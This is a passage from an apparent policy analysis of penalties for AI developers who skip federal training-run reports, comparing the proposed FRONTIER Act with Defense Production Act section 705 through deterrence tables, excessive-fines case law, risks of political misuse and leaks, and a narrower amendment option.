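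On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had been sharing with congressional offices. The draft would require outside evaluations but let the evaluators certify themselves, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). Published accounts do not mention whether it included the revenue-based penalties Anthropic had proposed in June. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company has promised to rewrite the preemption clause.

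### The deterrence estimate at $1 million a day

If Congress added quarterly training notices to the FRONTIER Act's reporting section, a company could be fined up to $1 million for each day a notice was late. The company in the earlier example sent all four notices on 31 January, a combined 615 days late. Its maximum penalty would rise from $800,000 under section 705 to $615 million, more than twice the cost of the training run.

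The table shows the chance of punishment at which the expected penalty equals the benefit of not reporting. The last column assumes the company pays a quarter of the maximum penalty, about the share Edwards Lifesciences paid in the merger case.

| Benefit of not reporting | Section 705: $800,000 | FRONTIER Act rate: $615 million | A quarter of that: $154 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $67,000 (saved paperwork) | 8% | 0.01% | 0.04% |
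| $5 million (value of secrecy) | Never deters | 0.8% | 3% |
| $100 million (value of secrecy) | Never deters | 16% | 65% |

At this rate, a company that only wanted to avoid paperwork would have no reason to skip reporting. Hiding a run to protect a secret worth $5 million would not be worth the risk either, if the company expected at least a 4% chance of punishment. For a secret worth $100 million, whether the company reported would depend mostly on how likely the agency was to discover the run, so money for investigators might do more good than a higher maximum penalty.

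A court might not allow a penalty anywhere near $615 million. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a man tried to leave the country with $357,144 in lawful cash without reporting it. The Supreme Court held that taking all of the money would violate the constitutional ban on excessive fines, because his only crime was failing to report. A developer could cite that decision if it had filed its notices late and caused no harm. The government would answer that the penalty was proportionate to a $280 million project and that the developer could have stopped the penalty from growing at any time by filing.

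### Political misuse and leaks

A penalty that can range from nothing to $615 million gives officials great power over a company. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, it is easy to imagine an administration seeking the maximum from a critic and settling with an ally for little. Congress could reduce this risk by having a judge set the amount, listing the factors that should determine it, and requiring the government to publish its settlements. A fixed minimum would also limit favoritism, but it would punish small mistakes harshly.

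Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, wrote that the power to block models was substantial and "should be guarded against abuse", in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. The company's draft bill would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court before blocking a model. Mowshowitz took the potential for abuse seriously but argued that the government must be able to stop a dangerous model immediately and defend its decision afterward.

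The concern is strongest for the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and courts could hear only constitutional claims against it until the Commerce Secretary issued a final order. A company that disobeyed for the full 45 days could owe $450 million. Reporting penalties are less open to abuse because a company can avoid them by filing an accurate report, without giving up its model or its revenue.

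Under the FRONTIER Act, incident reports and quarterly risk summaries would go to every state attorney general who asked for them, so dozens of offices might hold sensitive information that could leak. The bill exempts evaluators' reports from public records requests but not incident reports, though the general exemption for trade secrets might protect those. The AI Incident Reporting Act is stricter, exempting all reports from federal and state disclosure laws, but the department would have to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs of urgent reports within 48 hours.

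A training notice could avoid much of this danger by listing only the company's name, the cluster's location, the expected dates and the amount of computation. That would be enough for the government to know that a run was under way. Officials could inspect more sensitive details, such as the model's design and security plans, at the company's offices without taking copies.

### Amending section 705 instead

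Congress could make a much smaller change by amending the DPA. In a few sentences, it could add a daily civil penalty to section 705 and keep the penalties in force as long as the power to demand information. It could attach the amendment to the DPA's next extension. BIS could start quickly because it already has a survey regulation, a confidentiality rule and a subpoena procedure.

No bill appears to do this. H.R. 7688, the House bill to renew the DPA, would raise only the stated criminal fine.

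Raising the penalty in section 705 would affect every industry, because the section isn't limited to AI. BIS has planned for as many as 28,000 survey forms a year and assumed that 7,000 would go unanswered. If each unanswered form drew the $5,911 minimum civil penalty that applies to unanswered investment surveys, companies would owe about $41 million a year, and small manufacturers would probably owe much of it. A penalty of $1 million a day could bankrupt a machine shop that forgot one form. Congress would have to limit the higher penalty to AI developers or scale it to company size.

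Critics of the DPA would object to strengthening it. In *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for intervening in the economy, under an ever-expanding definition of national defense. Higher penalties would make it riskier for a company to refuse a demand that stretched that definition. A dedicated AI law would avoid much of this objection because Congress would decide what companies must report.

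An amended section 705 would still depend on the President wanting the information. Congress could fix that by directing BIS to survey AI developers every quarter. But the directive would lapse with the rest of the DPA unless Congress also added section 705 to the list of provisions that do not expire.
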